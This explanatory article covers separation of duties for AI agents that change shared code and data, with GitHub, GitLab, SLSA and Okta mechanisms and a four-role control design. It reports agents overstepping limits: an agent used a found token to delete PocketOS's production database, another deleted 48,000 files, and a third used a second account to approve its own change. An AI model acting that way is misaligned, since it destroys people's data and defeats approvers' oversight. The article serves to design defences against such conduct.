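# Separation of duties and approval controls for AI agents that write to shared data

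## What separation of duties is, and what happens without it

Separation of duties is the rule that no single actor may complete every step of a sensitive operation. Above all, whoever makes a change may not also approve it. Businesses used the rule to prevent fraud and error long before computers. For example, one clerk prepares a payment, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk writes the cheque. In computer security, an actor (also called a "principal") is any person or program that an access system identifies and holds permissions for. An AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools, can therefore be an actor too. Agents now write to shared code, records and databases, usually because a person, the requester, told them to. Applying the rule to such a change requires deciding who made it, who may approve it, and whether those are really two parties.

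### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Production is the live system that customers depend on. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had been working in staging, a separate environment for testing. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway.

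The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an API token, a string that a program presents in place of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, which deleted the volume holding the production database and the backups that Railway stored in the same volume. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

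One credential was enough to do all of the following:

- pick a volume, including one outside the environment the task concerned
- order its deletion
- confirm the order, since Railway's interface for programs treated a valid token as sufficient consent
- carry the deletion out immediately, with no waiting period
- put the volume's own backups out of the customer's reach

Only Crane reports the staging task, the credential mismatch, the token's original purpose and the nine seconds. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, that nobody had told it to delete a database, and that the token carried the broadest access Railway offers. Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.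 This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain its actions afterwards produces plausible text that need not describe what led to them.

The two accounts differ about the tokens. Crane wrote that customers could not limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, limited to one workspace or to a single environment within one project, but concedes that the easiest option led users to the broadest kind. Both accounts can be largely right, because the narrower tokens he lists limit where a program may act. He mentions permissions for particular actions only for third-party apps that a user signs in to. A token for one project's production environment might therefore still have deleted that project's database.

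Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. Railway also kept off-site backups against disasters, and Abdelwahab reports that the company later recovered everything from the deleted database; the customer's backups had only looked unavailable. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026), called the recovery "apparently in full" and reproduced Crane's message of 27 April announcing it. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* dates the restoration to Sunday evening but says that a three-month gap remained. That gap matches what Crane described on Saturday, before Railway's recovery, so the claim is probably out of date.

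Another Railway customer had already lost a database through the same request. The support thread *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026) records that on 13 April, eleven days earlier, a customer trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes deleted the wrong one. A Railway employee replied, in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the website. The weakness therefore did not depend on an agent, though agents can delete data faster. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported in September that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

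After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour window to requests from programs (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). This is a good fix, but it falls short of separation of duties because it gives somebody the chance to object without requiring anybody to agree. Elsewhere, Railway distinguishes between humans and agents. Its command for deleting files from a volume does not run when an AI agent invokes it, so a human must run it. Crane asked for something closer to the classical rule, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. Of the forms he suggested, typing the volume's name would add little protection because an agent can do that too. A message to a person's phone would involve a second party, as long as the agent cannot read messages on the phone.

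### From the ledger to the computer

Bookkeepers developed separation of duties for paper records. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) describes a payment voucher as a form with blanks for the amount, the account and the signatures. A clerk fills it in, a supervisor signs it, and a second clerk issues the cheque and debits the account on a ledger card, which includes a reference to the voucher. Fraud then requires two clerks and a supervisor to collude. Each step is recorded on the form, so anyone who handles it can see whose signature is missing. But a paper form can't prevent a clerk from signing twice, so the control depends on colleagues to refuse improper vouchers and on auditors to find them later.

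*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, states a general version as one of eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. The principle, called separation of privilege and credited to a 1973 observation by Roger Needham, is that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. The keys can be given to "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals", so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. The paper's examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people both give the correct command. It also describes a user who wants a file to change only if two users agree, which is nearly the modern practice of two-party review.

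Separation of duties, often presented as a defence against thieves, also protects against accidents. PocketOS's agent accidentally misused a valid key, and requiring a second key held by someone else would have helped just as much as it would against a thief.

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, brought the accountant's version of separation of duties into computer security in April 1987. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that earlier research had focused on the defence establishment's concern with secrecy and neglected integrity (the protection of data against improper change), which mattered more to commerce. Their policy combined separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail (a time-ordered record of who did what to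 which data).

A well-formed transaction is a procedure that takes data from one consistent state to another. Double-entry bookkeeping is the standard example. A clerk who posts an amount to one account must post the matching amount to another, so that the books still balance. In Clark and Wilson's model, users can change protected data only by running such procedures, and the system keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which data.

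Someone must first establish that a procedure keeps the data consistent. Clark and Wilson called this certification, and they barred whoever certifies a procedure from running it. Without that rule, a payroll employee could certify a payment routine that pays her a little extra each month and then run it herself, and every run would look regular.

A record can be consistent with everything else in the computer and still be false. For example, a balanced entry can record a delivery that never arrived. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, a 1990 conference paper by Nash and Poland, explains that separation of duties addresses this problem. The system usually cannot check a record against the world directly, so it divides the operation into parts and assigns each to a different person. A false delivery record would then get through only if the clerk who counts the crates and the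 officer who checks the invoice were both wrong, or both dishonest, in ways that agree.

### Static and dynamic separation

Static separation of duties bars anyone from holding two conflicting roles, while dynamic separation lets a person hold both but not use both on the same item.

Nash and Poland illustrate the difference with a purchasing department, where data entry clerks record invoices, purchasing officers verify them, and supervisors authorise payment. A static policy restricts each group to its own step. They observe that in real offices an idle purchasing officer enters invoices when there is a backlog, and a supervisor verifies a complicated one, but an officer never verifies an invoice she entered herself. So they propose that a user may carry out a step on an item if she has permission for that type of step and has carried out no other step on that item.

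For the two steps that matter most in what follows, the rule fits on one line. Let *x* be a single change to shared data. Then for every *x* that takes effect:

approver(*x*) ≠ author(*x*)

The static rule is stricter. If *W* is the set of actors who may write changes and *A* is the set who may approve them, static separation requires that *W* and *A* have no member in common. Whoever wrote *x* is in *W* and whoever approved it is in *A*, so the two must differ, as the dynamic rule requires. The dynamic rule can hold without the static one, as when two colleagues both write changes and approve only each other's.

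The dynamic rule needs more bookkeeping, because the system must remember who has done what to each item. Nash and Poland give every item a label with one slot for each type of step. When someone completes a step, the system writes that user's name in the slot, and it refuses anyone whose name is already in another slot. If someone then changes the data in a way that undermines an earlier step, the system clears that step's slot and the step must be repeated. This is an early form of approval binding, which ties an approval to the exact content approved, so that any later change invalidates it. Without it, an author could get a harmless change approved and then swap in a different one.

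Sandhu applies separation of duties to each voucher, and lets an account change only as a result of a completed voucher. A voucher has a short life and a handful of steps, but an account may take hundreds of entries from a few dozen clerks, so requiring a different person for every entry would be unworkable. In a shared data table, the equivalent of the voucher is the proposed change. The same two people can keep writing and approving changes for years, as long as neither approves their own.

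Rigid rules cause problems of their own. At lunchtime, the only person in the office with authority to approve an item may be the one who entered it. Nash and Poland warn that if the rules simply forbid her to go on, staff will break them, for example by "borrowing" passwords. They suggest letting a second authorised person redo the first step and take responsibility for it, much as one person crosses out a signature and another signs. Password borrowing is an older form of the problem with the PocketOS token, in which the system accepts a valid credential but cannot detect that the wrong party is presenting it.

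### The modern standard, and least privilege

Separation of duties is control AC-5 in Special Publication 800-53, a widely used catalogue of security controls maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The control requires an organisation to identify and document the duties of individuals that require separation, and to define access permissions that support the separation. According to the accompanying discussion, the purpose is to reduce the risk of harmful activity "without collusion". The discussion adds that staff who administer access permissions should not also administer audit functions, and that organisations should look across all their systems because a violation can span several. STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*, a reprint of the control, places it in the baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems.

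AC-5 lets the organisation choose which duties to separate. It does not state that the approver of a change must be different from its author, so the organisation has to write that rule itself.

People often confuse separation of duties with least privilege, which is the next control in the catalogue (AC-6) and also one of the 1975 principles. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An actor can meet that rule and still control a process from start to finish, if its job includes every step. Separation of duties prevents this by limiting how much of the process any one actor can carry out.

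A system can have least privilege without separation of duties, or separation of duties without least privilege. Suppose a company runs a program whose only task is to delete expired volumes, and gives it only the permission it needs to do that. This satisfies least privilege, but a bug in the program can still destroy live data with nobody else involved. Now suppose two administrators both have far more access than they need, but the system deletes data only when both agree. This is separation of duties with poor least privilege. Either control would have stopped the deletion at PocketOS. A token that worked only for web domains could not have deleted the volume, and if a second approver had been required, even a token with full access could only have been used to request the deletion.

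The two controls are also worded differently, which matters for agents. AC-6 covers users and "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent well, while AC-5 refers to individuals and roles. An organisation can give an agent a role, but AC-5 doesn't specify whether an agent and its requester count as two separate parties. NIST intends to publish guidance on applying the catalogue to agents. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (the title follows a US order of September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" for AI) still listed the single-agent and multi-agent guidance as proposed. In a January 2026 plan, NIST (2026) put the agent volume last of five and expected to finish the series in 2027. The plan's sample controls, which concern predictive models, include AC-6 but not AC-5. The omission means little, because NIST calls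 the list incomplete and assumes that organisations have already put the moderate baseline in place.

### A shared table with three actors

For example, a researcher might notice that forty rows in her laboratory's shared table of melting points look far too high, conclude that somebody entered them in Fahrenheit, and tell her agent to convert them to Celsius. The agent drafts the change. The curator responsible for the table compares the draft with the instrument files and approves it before the table is changed. A log records each step.

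The four powers to assign are writing changes, approving them, editing the log, and changing the rules about who may do what. They can be paired in six ways.

| Powers in one pair of hands | What the holder could do alone | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and approving | Put any value into the table | For each change |
| Writing and editing the log | Alter values, then remove the trace or put another name on it | At all times |
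| Writing and changing the rules | Make herself an approver, or abolish approval | At all times |
| Approving and editing the log | Invent, backdate or erase an approval | At all times |
| Approving and changing the rules | Give herself a second account to write from | At all times |
| Editing the log and changing the rules | Grant a permission, use it, withdraw it, delete the record | At all times |

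All six need to be kept separate, but only the first can be dynamic. If the curator wants to correct a value herself, she can write the change and have the researcher approve it. The other five can't be assigned item by item, because the log and the rules cover every change.

The power to change the rules is the easiest to overlook. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way a man called O'Hara could access file X. Answering that means checking whether he has access now, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who can change it, and so on up. The same check applies to the agent. If it has no permission to approve but can edit the settings file that names the approvers, it can give itself that permission.

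Saltzer and Schroeder doubt that a reliable record of misuse could replace more elaborate prevention, because a clever attacker can undo records kept inside the computer. A log is therefore very weak evidence against a writer who can edit it.

The laboratory has two people and a program, and it can separate the four powers without hiring more people. Nobody needs to edit the log, so the system can be set up only to add entries, which eliminates that power and three of the six pairs that must be kept separate. The laboratory can treat a change to the rules like any other change, which one person proposes and the other approves, so that neither can change the rules alone. It must then decide who approves the agent's forty conversions.

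### Two names, one judgement

Suppose the researcher approves the changes herself. The log shows the agent as author and her as approver, so a system that compares account names will accept the change. But she chose the rows, supplied the reason and gave the instruction. If the rows were in Celsius all along and the samples really did melt at those temperatures, she has approved her own mistake, which the agent carried out. Code-hosting services have had to decide whether the agent and the requester count as one actor here. The broader term self-approval covers approval by the actor that made the change or by another actor under the same control, and comparing account names catches only the first.

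The chance that a wrong change reaches the table is the chance that the draft is wrong multiplied by the chance that the approver misses the error, *given that the draft is wrong*. As an invented example, suppose one draft in twenty is wrong and an approver who checks the instrument files misses one error in five. Then one change in a hundred goes in wrong. If the approver starts from the same false belief as the author, she misses nearly every error that comes from it, and the rate for errors of that kind climbs back towards one in twenty, even though every change still has a second signature.

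In 1990 some authors argued that splitting preparation, approval and payment has no further benefit once a program makes the approval decision. They thought a single program could do all three, as long as its programmer was not the one using it. Sandhu disagreed. He wanted three separate programs, with no one programmer able to modify all of them. This applies the separation to the people who write the software, and it works because a reader can trace each program to its author and check that the authors differ. Such separation is harder to establish with language models. The agent that drafts a change and the agent that checks it may run on the same model, take instructions from the same requester and read the same misleading file. Even two models from different companies may share errors.

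A human approver can also lose independence. The curator who opens the instrument files has evidence that neither the researcher nor the agent supplied. If she is busy and reads only the agent's summary ("converted 40 rows from Fahrenheit"), she is judging the researcher's belief as the agent worded it. Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys protect the box only while two separate parties hold them, and Clark and Wilson's divided steps catch an error only if the second person looks at something the first did not control. An access system can check that two accounts took part in a change, but it has to infer from who controls each account and what each party saw whether they judged the change independently.

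## Code hosting: who counts as the author of an agent's change

GitHub and GitLab are code-hosting services that store a project's files along with every earlier version. Research groups use them for data files as well as code. Someone who wants to change a file usually edits it on a branch, a line of versions separate from the shared one, and then asks to merge the branch into the shared version. GitHub calls this request a pull request, and GitLab calls it a merge request. A project can require approvals before anyone merges, so the service needs a rule about whose approval counts when an agent has written the change.

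Such a rule has to settle both attribution, which is whether the log shows the agent as an actor distinct from its requester, and independence, which is whether the two are separate enough that one can approve the other's work. People often confuse these questions, but an agent can have its own name in the log while its requester decides everything it does.

Recording an agent's changes under the agent's own account can weaken the approval control if nothing else changes. If a researcher edits a file herself, the change carries her name and the service can stop her from approving it. If she has an agent make the same edit from its own account, the change carries the agent's name. The log is more informative, but a service that only compares account names will let her approve a change she ordered.

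### How delegated access works

In delegated access, a program acts for a named person and the system identifies both. A typical sequence runs as follows:

1. The researcher signs in, and her organisation's identity service issues a token that identifies her.
2. The agent presents that token with its own credentials and asks for a new token to use with a particular database. It lists the permissions it wants.
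3. The identity service compares the list with what the researcher may do and with what the agent may do. It refuses the request if anything on the list falls outside either.
4. The agent sends the new token, which contains both identities, to the database. The database can then apply its own limits and log who acted for whom.

Let *U* be the set of things the user may do, *G* the set the agent may do, and *R* the set the database offers to anyone. The agent's effective permission *P* is the overlap:

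*P* = *U* ∩ *G* ∩ *R*

Two common shortcuts each leave out a term. A program that uses the person's login has no permissions of its own, so *G* is missing. It can do whatever she can do, and the log shows only her. A program that runs on a service account (a program's own account, not a person's) may leave out *U*. If that account has broad access, an employee can use the program to reach data she can't open herself.

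*An AI agent is not a service app* (2026), from the identity software company Okta, demonstrates the service-account problem with salary data. Okta set up a server with three permissions: read your own pay, read everyone's pay, and change anyone's pay. Charlie, an engineer, could read only his own. Alice, who plans compensation, could read everyone's, and Bob, who runs finance, held all three permissions. An assistant agent then requested permissions on behalf of each of them, asking for a little more each time.

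When Okta registered the agent as an ordinary service application, the server granted every request. Charlie's agent received permission to read and change every salary in the company, and Alice's received permission to change pay. When Okta gave the agent its own identity and used delegated access, the server refused all three excessive requests entirely, rather than granting only the part that Charlie or Alice was entitled to. Bob's agent, the control, received all three permissions under both arrangements.

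Okta published the decoded tokens, which are good evidence of the permissions its server issued. The test is weaker evidence against service accounts in general, because Okta configured both setups, sells the one that performed better and helped write the protocol behind it. The excessive token for Charlie's agent included Charlie's e-mail address, which Okta does not discuss. The server had therefore identified him and still issued permissions he did not hold. Naming a person in a token restricts the agent only if the server also checks that person's permissions.

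Limiting an agent to its user's permissions to shrink its reach, as Okta suggests, would have done little to protect PocketOS, whose deletion Okta cites as a similar failure. The token the agent found belonged to the company's founder, who was entitled to delete his own production database. When the user's permissions (*U*) include everything, the overlap is the same as the agent's own permissions (*G*), so those have to be narrow too.

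AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives related advice in *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*. Each type of agent should have its own role, which is a set of permissions that an identity takes on for a session. An agent that acts for a user should carry the user's identity as a statement inside its token and never hold the user's credentials. AWS also advises barring agents from roles meant for human operators, both in the settings of those roles and through an organisation-wide policy. The policy identifies agents by a tag, so it would not cover an untagged agent.

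Barring agents from taking on human roles matters a great deal for approval. If an organisation let only human operators approve changes, an agent that could take on an operator's role could approve its own change, and the log would record that an operator had approved it.

### GitLab: the agent commits, the person is the author

GitLab's agents run on service accounts, but unlike Okta's service application, they are still limited by the access of the human instructing them. Under this arrangement, which GitLab (2025) introduced as composite identity, an agent's request succeeds only if both the service account and that human have access to the resource.

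According to GitLab's user guide, *Composite identity*, the agent works with the more restrictive of two roles: the requester's and the service account's. The service account has the Developer role, so an agent working for a Maintainer, who has more permissions, still works as a Developer. The limit on projects is looser, because the agent can reach any project that the requester can access and that includes the service account, even if the requester has never used the agent there. A task in one project can therefore affect another, much as the PocketOS agent's work in staging affected production.

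The service account makes the commits (saved sets of changes) and opens the merge request, but GitLab records the human as its author. GitLab says it does this for compliance and names four frameworks that typically require separation of duties, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on company accounts. In GitLab's view, the human directed the work, the service account was a proxy for the human's intent, and prompting an AI system to write code is "equivalent to writing the code yourself".

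GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a page for people who develop GitLab itself, describes the loophole that composite identity closes. By default, the author of a merge request cannot approve it. If GitLab recorded the service account as the author, the requester could approve the merge request despite this rule.

Git, the underlying version-control software, stores two names with each commit: the author, who wrote the content, and the committer, who added it to the repository. For commits that an agent pushes directly, GitLab records the service account as the author and the person who requested the change as the committer. The history then shows that an agent wrote the change, and GitLab's approval rules can still identify the requester when checking that an approver is independent. Since version 19.3, GitLab's audit entries have also used the form "*service account* on behalf of *user*".

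In February 2025, GitLab called the service account of its first such agent, Amazon Q, the "primary author" and the human the secondary one. It has since reversed the labels, so the human is now the primary author.

How much the rule achieves depends on several settings, which GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* sets out:

- The bar on authors is on by default, but an author can edit the approval rule on her own merge request and override it unless the project forbids such edits. She would then hold both the power to write and the power to change the rules.
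- The bar on committers is off by default. If a researcher sends an agent to add commits to a colleague's merge request, she becomes a committer there and not the author, so she can approve a change that her own agent partly wrote.
- GitLab removes existing approvals when somebody adds further changes, unless the project turns this off. This is a form of approval binding.

A project that relies on GitLab to separate requester and approver should therefore forbid edits to the approval rule and also bar committers from approving. Even then, earlier committers may regain the right to approve if another person rebases the work (replays the commits on top of a newer version), because Git records that person as the committer. To avoid this, GitLab keeps the human requester as committer when an agent's service account rebases through GitLab's API.

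Scheduled runs, such as an agent that starts at two every night, are the main exception to composite identity because there is no person to name. GitLab's *Enable SAs to run system-triggered Duo flows without composite identity*, the proposal that introduced the code, gives the agent a token that contains no user and expires after an hour. The service account owns the run, and GitLab permanently marks the run as scheduled. The service account must be active, belong to the project and not have access to the entire GitLab installation. GitLab's developers listed eight checks for the new code, on matters such as the token's contents and the rejection of blocked accounts, but none concerns who may approve the result.

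In a scheduled run, the service account is both author and committer. As far as GitLab's documentation shows, the self-approval rule then bars only the service account from approving the change. A researcher could write the instructions, schedule the agent for the evening and approve its merge request in the morning, although she would have been the author if she had started the agent by hand with the same instructions. GitLab logs when such automations are created or changed, so an auditor might later connect her to the merge request. A stronger rule would treat whoever last edited the schedule or its instructions as an author of everything the schedule produces.

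### GitHub: the requester's approval does not count

GitHub faced the reverse of this problem before it had a coding agent. GitHub Actions, its automation service, runs scripts that a project's members write. A member could propose a change and have a script approve it, which met the approval requirement although no other person had looked at the change. GitHub (2022) therefore added a setting to stop Actions from approving pull requests, but initially left such approvals allowed to avoid breaking existing scripts. A rule against self-approval needs to cover a person using a program to approve her own change, as well as a person approving a change her agent wrote.

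GitHub's agent, Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent), takes a task from a person and opens a pull request. The agent can push to only one branch, and only people with write access can give it tasks. GitHub lists Copilot as the author of each commit and the requester as co-author, and adds a link to the agent's session log. Because GitHub, unlike GitLab, names the agent as the author, it needs a separate rule to keep the requester from approving the pull request.

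GitHub's rule on requesters approving Copilot's pull requests has had much the same effect since 2025, but its wording has changed. In July 2025, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* said that users who had started a pull request by assigning an issue (a recorded task) to Copilot "won't be able to approve" it. By May 2026, requesters could approve, but their approval would not count towards the required number. The new text also covered anyone who asked Copilot to create a pull request, however they asked. The September 2026 version, *Review output from Copilot*, still excludes the requester's approval from the count and adds that "another reviewer" must approve before the merge.

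The later version gives a better record because a requester who has read the agent's work can now publicly register her agreement without GitHub counting it as a second person's approval.

The rule applies only where a project requires approvals. In other projects, GitHub still requires a human to review and merge the agent's work, but that human can be the person who requested it. The May 2026 text excludes only the person who asked for the pull request. If the curator asks Copilot to rewrite half of the change during her review and then approves the rewrite, the text doesn't exclude her, even though she requested part of what she approved.

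GitHub also uses "approve" for letting a project's automated scripts run on Copilot's work, which is not evidence that anyone has agreed to the change itself. By default, a person with write access must permit this, because the scripts may have access to passwords and other secrets. In *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, GitHub compares Copilot's position to that of an outside contributor and lets administrators drop the step.

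### Can Copilot approve Copilot's change?

GitHub also sells an AI reviewer, Copilot code review. In September 2025, according to GitHub's *Using Copilot code review*, it always left a comment rather than an approval, so its reviews did not count towards a project's approval requirement. A year later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced an option for administrators to let Copilot submit approvals that count. Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, but this assessment does not affect merging.

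The option is off by default and still in public preview. An enterprise can forbid it everywhere, an organisation can allow it for chosen repositories, and a repository's administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. A laboratory could, for example, let Copilot approve changes to its documentation but require a person to approve changes to its data folder. If anyone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval.

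GitHub's documentation suggests that such an approval can count even when Copilot wrote the change, although GitHub never says so outright. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot code review would fully review pull requests from Copilot cloud agent, which had previously received limited reviews. GitHub describes Copilot's approval as satisfying the requirement "the same way a teammate's approval would" and lists no exception for Copilot's own pull requests. The rule on requesters requires "another reviewer" but does not specify a human.

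The evidence on the other side predates the option. In April 2026, GitHub wrote that a human must review and merge the agent's pull requests and that the agent cannot approve them. The ban on approving applies to the cloud agent, and the reviewer is a different program with its own account. An organisation that wants a human approver for Copilot's work should therefore leave the option off, or test it on a harmless file before relying on an exclusion that GitHub has not promised.

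If Copilot's approval counts, a researcher could ask Copilot for a change, get its approval and merge the change without any other person seeing it, even though her own approval would not count.

Copilot's cloud agent and Copilot code review are more closely linked than their separate accounts suggest. By default, the cloud agent has Copilot code review check its work and tries to fix any problems found before it finishes. A later approval from the same reviewer therefore repeats a check that has already shaped the change. The reviewer also takes its instructions for a project from the branch under review, which GitHub says is so that people can test new instructions before merging them. The author of a change can therefore alter the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request. GitHub could prevent this by reading the instructions from the shared version whenever Copilot's approval counts.

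Cursor, which makes the coding agent in the PocketOS case, treats its approval agent's approval of its cloud agent's changes as intended behaviour. In *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, a customer, Reid_Greer, complained that the approval agent was withholding approval from these changes. Cursor's staff replied that they had changed this, and asked whether clean changes now received automatic approval.

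### Trusted persons and trusted robots

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public specification for protecting software against tampering. Version 1.2 has four levels for source code, and the highest, Level 4, requires two-party review. The definitions in SLSA's *Source* restrict who the two parties can be. A trusted person is "a human who is authorized by the organization to propose and approve changes". A trusted robot is automation the organization has authorised to act in explicitly defined contexts, and whose identity and codebase no single person can influence.

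Two or more trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must agree to the final revision, so anything added during review must also be reviewed. Their approval applies only to one context, such as a particular branch of a particular repository. A trusted person is human by definition, so Copilot's approval cannot count toward the two, regardless of GitHub's settings.

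SLSA does not discuss an agent that uploads on a person's behalf, so its treatment of an agent's change is less clear. If the requester counts as the uploader, which fits GitLab's attribution, one review by a colleague is enough. If the agent counts as the uploader, two humans must review the change. GitHub names Copilot as the author, so under the second reading a GitHub project that requires one approval might fall short of Level 4, even though the requester cannot approve the change.

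The stricter reading has a good argument behind it. A person who writes a change by hand has normally read it, so two people know its contents after a colleague's review, but if she asks an agent for the change, she may never open the file. GitLab's claim that prompting is equivalent to writing is sensible for deciding who is responsible and who may not approve, but it overstates what the requester knows. If the colleague's approval is the only one required, perhaps only one human has read the change. A project can fix this by asking the requester to review the final version too, without counting her review as the independent one.

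The SLSA team disagreed for some time about whether to include two-party review. While drafting Level 4, they explained that many enterprises adopt the control early, but that a project with a single maintainer may find it very hard to meet. They included it because they considered it the strongest control against many of the ways to tamper with source code, and put it at Level 4, the top level, so that small projects could still reach the three below. To reduce the burden, they suggested that reviewers concentrate on security. Dataset reviewers also need to check for factual errors that are not security flaws, such as a wrong melting point.

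The SLSA specification allows an organisation to exempt a trusted robot from a policy permanently, for example by letting it merge changes without review by two people. Its examples are Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside software that a project uses, and bots that copy code from one repository to another.

A general-purpose agent is a poor candidate for this exemption because one person's request decides what it writes, and the condition is meant to stop one person from steering a program that can skip review. The agent might still meet the literal definition, since a request does not change its codebase. An agent with one narrow job and fixed, reviewed instructions is a better candidate, provided that the files it reads cannot redirect it.

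GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* describes a feature of version 18.2 that lets chosen service accounts bypass approval policies, for jobs such as automated version updates. An organisation that uses it should check that no exempt account belongs to an agent that takes requests from individuals.

### One data file under each system

Suppose the laboratory keeps its table of melting points in a file on a code host, and the researcher asks an agent to convert the forty Fahrenheit values in that file to Celsius. The project requires one approval, and only the researcher and the curator can give it.

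On GitHub, the researcher assigns the task to Copilot, which creates a branch, converts the values and opens a pull request in its own name. She checks the forty rows and approves, but the pull request stays blocked. The curator compares the rows with the instrument files, finds that three of the values were already in Celsius, and asks the researcher to have them restored. After Copilot corrects the branch, the curator checks the file again and approves, and the researcher merges. Two people have now looked at the final version, and the curator used evidence that the researcher had not supplied.

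The outcome depends on the service and its settings:

| System and setting | Recorded author | Does the researcher's approval count? | Who can supply the required approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, Copilot's approvals off | Copilot, with the researcher as co-author | No | The curator |
| GitHub, Copilot's approvals on for this file | Copilot, with the researcher as co-author | No | The curator or, it appears, Copilot |
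| GitLab, the researcher starts the agent | The researcher for the merge request, the service account for the commits | No, unless somebody overrides the default | The curator |
| GitLab, the agent runs on a schedule the researcher set | The service account | Apparently yes | The researcher or the curator |
| SLSA Level 4 | SLSA leaves this to the host | Yes, as one of two people | The researcher and the curator together |
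| SLSA Level 4 with a robot exception | SLSA leaves this to the host | The exception removes the need for it | Nobody needs to |
| Either host, the agent uses the researcher's login | The researcher | No, if the project bars authors | The curator |

In every row, the researcher is mistaken about the three values in the same way. Only the settings that require the curator's approval involve someone likely to notice the mistake. Two GitHub projects can both require one approval, but a single option can make the curator's approval mandatory in one and not in the other.

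### When the agent uses its user's login

Many agents have no account on the code host. They run on a person's computer and use whatever login or token they find there, so the host cannot distinguish the agent from the person. GitLab's composite identity does not cover its own chat agent, either on the website or in a code editor. A GitLab feature that writes fixes for security flaws has also had this problem. In a request for improvement, GitLab noted that the feature created commits and merge requests under the name of the user who started it, and that customers might need to know whether a person or an AI system wrote the code, for liability and regulatory reasons.

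When a researcher and an agent share a login, the host records her as the author of the agent's changes and stops her from approving them. This happens to keep approval independent, as GitLab's attribution rule was designed to do. However, nobody can tell from the account name which changes she typed herself and which the agent made without her ever reading them.

The problem is more serious for changes by other people, because the curator's login can approve the researcher's work. If an agent on the curator's computer uses her login, it can approve that work too, and the host will record the approval as hers. The log would then show a change by one person and an approval by another, as separation of duties requires, even though one agent wrote the change and a second agent approved it. Every check described so far would pass, including SLSA's requirement for two trusted persons, because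 the host identifies people by their accounts.

Organisations can narrow this gap by giving agents separate identities that lack permission to approve changes, as AWS advises, and by keeping approvers' credentials off the machines where agents work. GitLab lets a group require approvers to enter a password or sign in again before each approval. This stops an agent that has inherited an open session, but not one that can read the password or operate the sign-in page. GitLab connects the feature with electronic signatures under US federal rules.

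Separate accounts help only if the agent cannot get another one. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent under test used a second account to vouch for its own change, which a human maintainer refused to accept. A project should count approvals only from accounts it has assigned to known people, and treat support from any other account as a comment.

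## Four separate roles around one agent: a design and its test

A code host can require a second account's approval because every change to the shared version passes through it. An agent that runs commands on a computer can change or delete files there with no such check. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) placed four separate roles between an agent and the operating system and measured how many harmful actions got through at each stage of building the design. Jing, an independent researcher, named the design after the Three Departments of imperial China, where one office drafted edicts, another reviewed them and a third carried them out.

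### One action, four roles

Suppose the laboratory keeps its melting points in a file on a shared computer, and the researcher's agent has written a script to convert the forty Fahrenheit values. Under Jing's design, the script would pass through these roles:

1. The planner drafts the action. It saves the script in a holding area and asks to run it.
2. The gate compares the request with a list of 17 rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" means that a person must approve on the spot. If nobody answers in time, the system records a denial and attributes it to no individual.
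3. The executor, which holds the privileges needed to run the script, checks the approval again and then runs it.
4. The auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. It takes no part in the decision.

The gate is a program with no language model, so it always gives the same answer to the same request under the same rules. The agent cannot write to the gate, the rules or the log. This separates the power to write from the powers to approve, edit the log and change the rules.

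Jing requires a person, rather than the agent, to answer an "ask", but that person can be the requester. The researcher who ordered the conversion could therefore approve it. GitHub and GitLab try to prevent this kind of self-approval, and a laboratory that adopted the design would have to add its own rule against it.

The agent can submit its request as command text or as a typed request, which is a form with fixed fields: an operation from a closed list, the full path of each file, and arguments of a stated type. For the melting points, the form might contain "replace file", the path of the table and the path of the corrected copy. Command text is harder to judge because many commands have the same effect, and a rule that matches text will miss some of them. With either format, the gate can use its rules to check whether the agent may replace this file, but not whether the forty values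 were in Fahrenheit.

### Approving exact bytes, once

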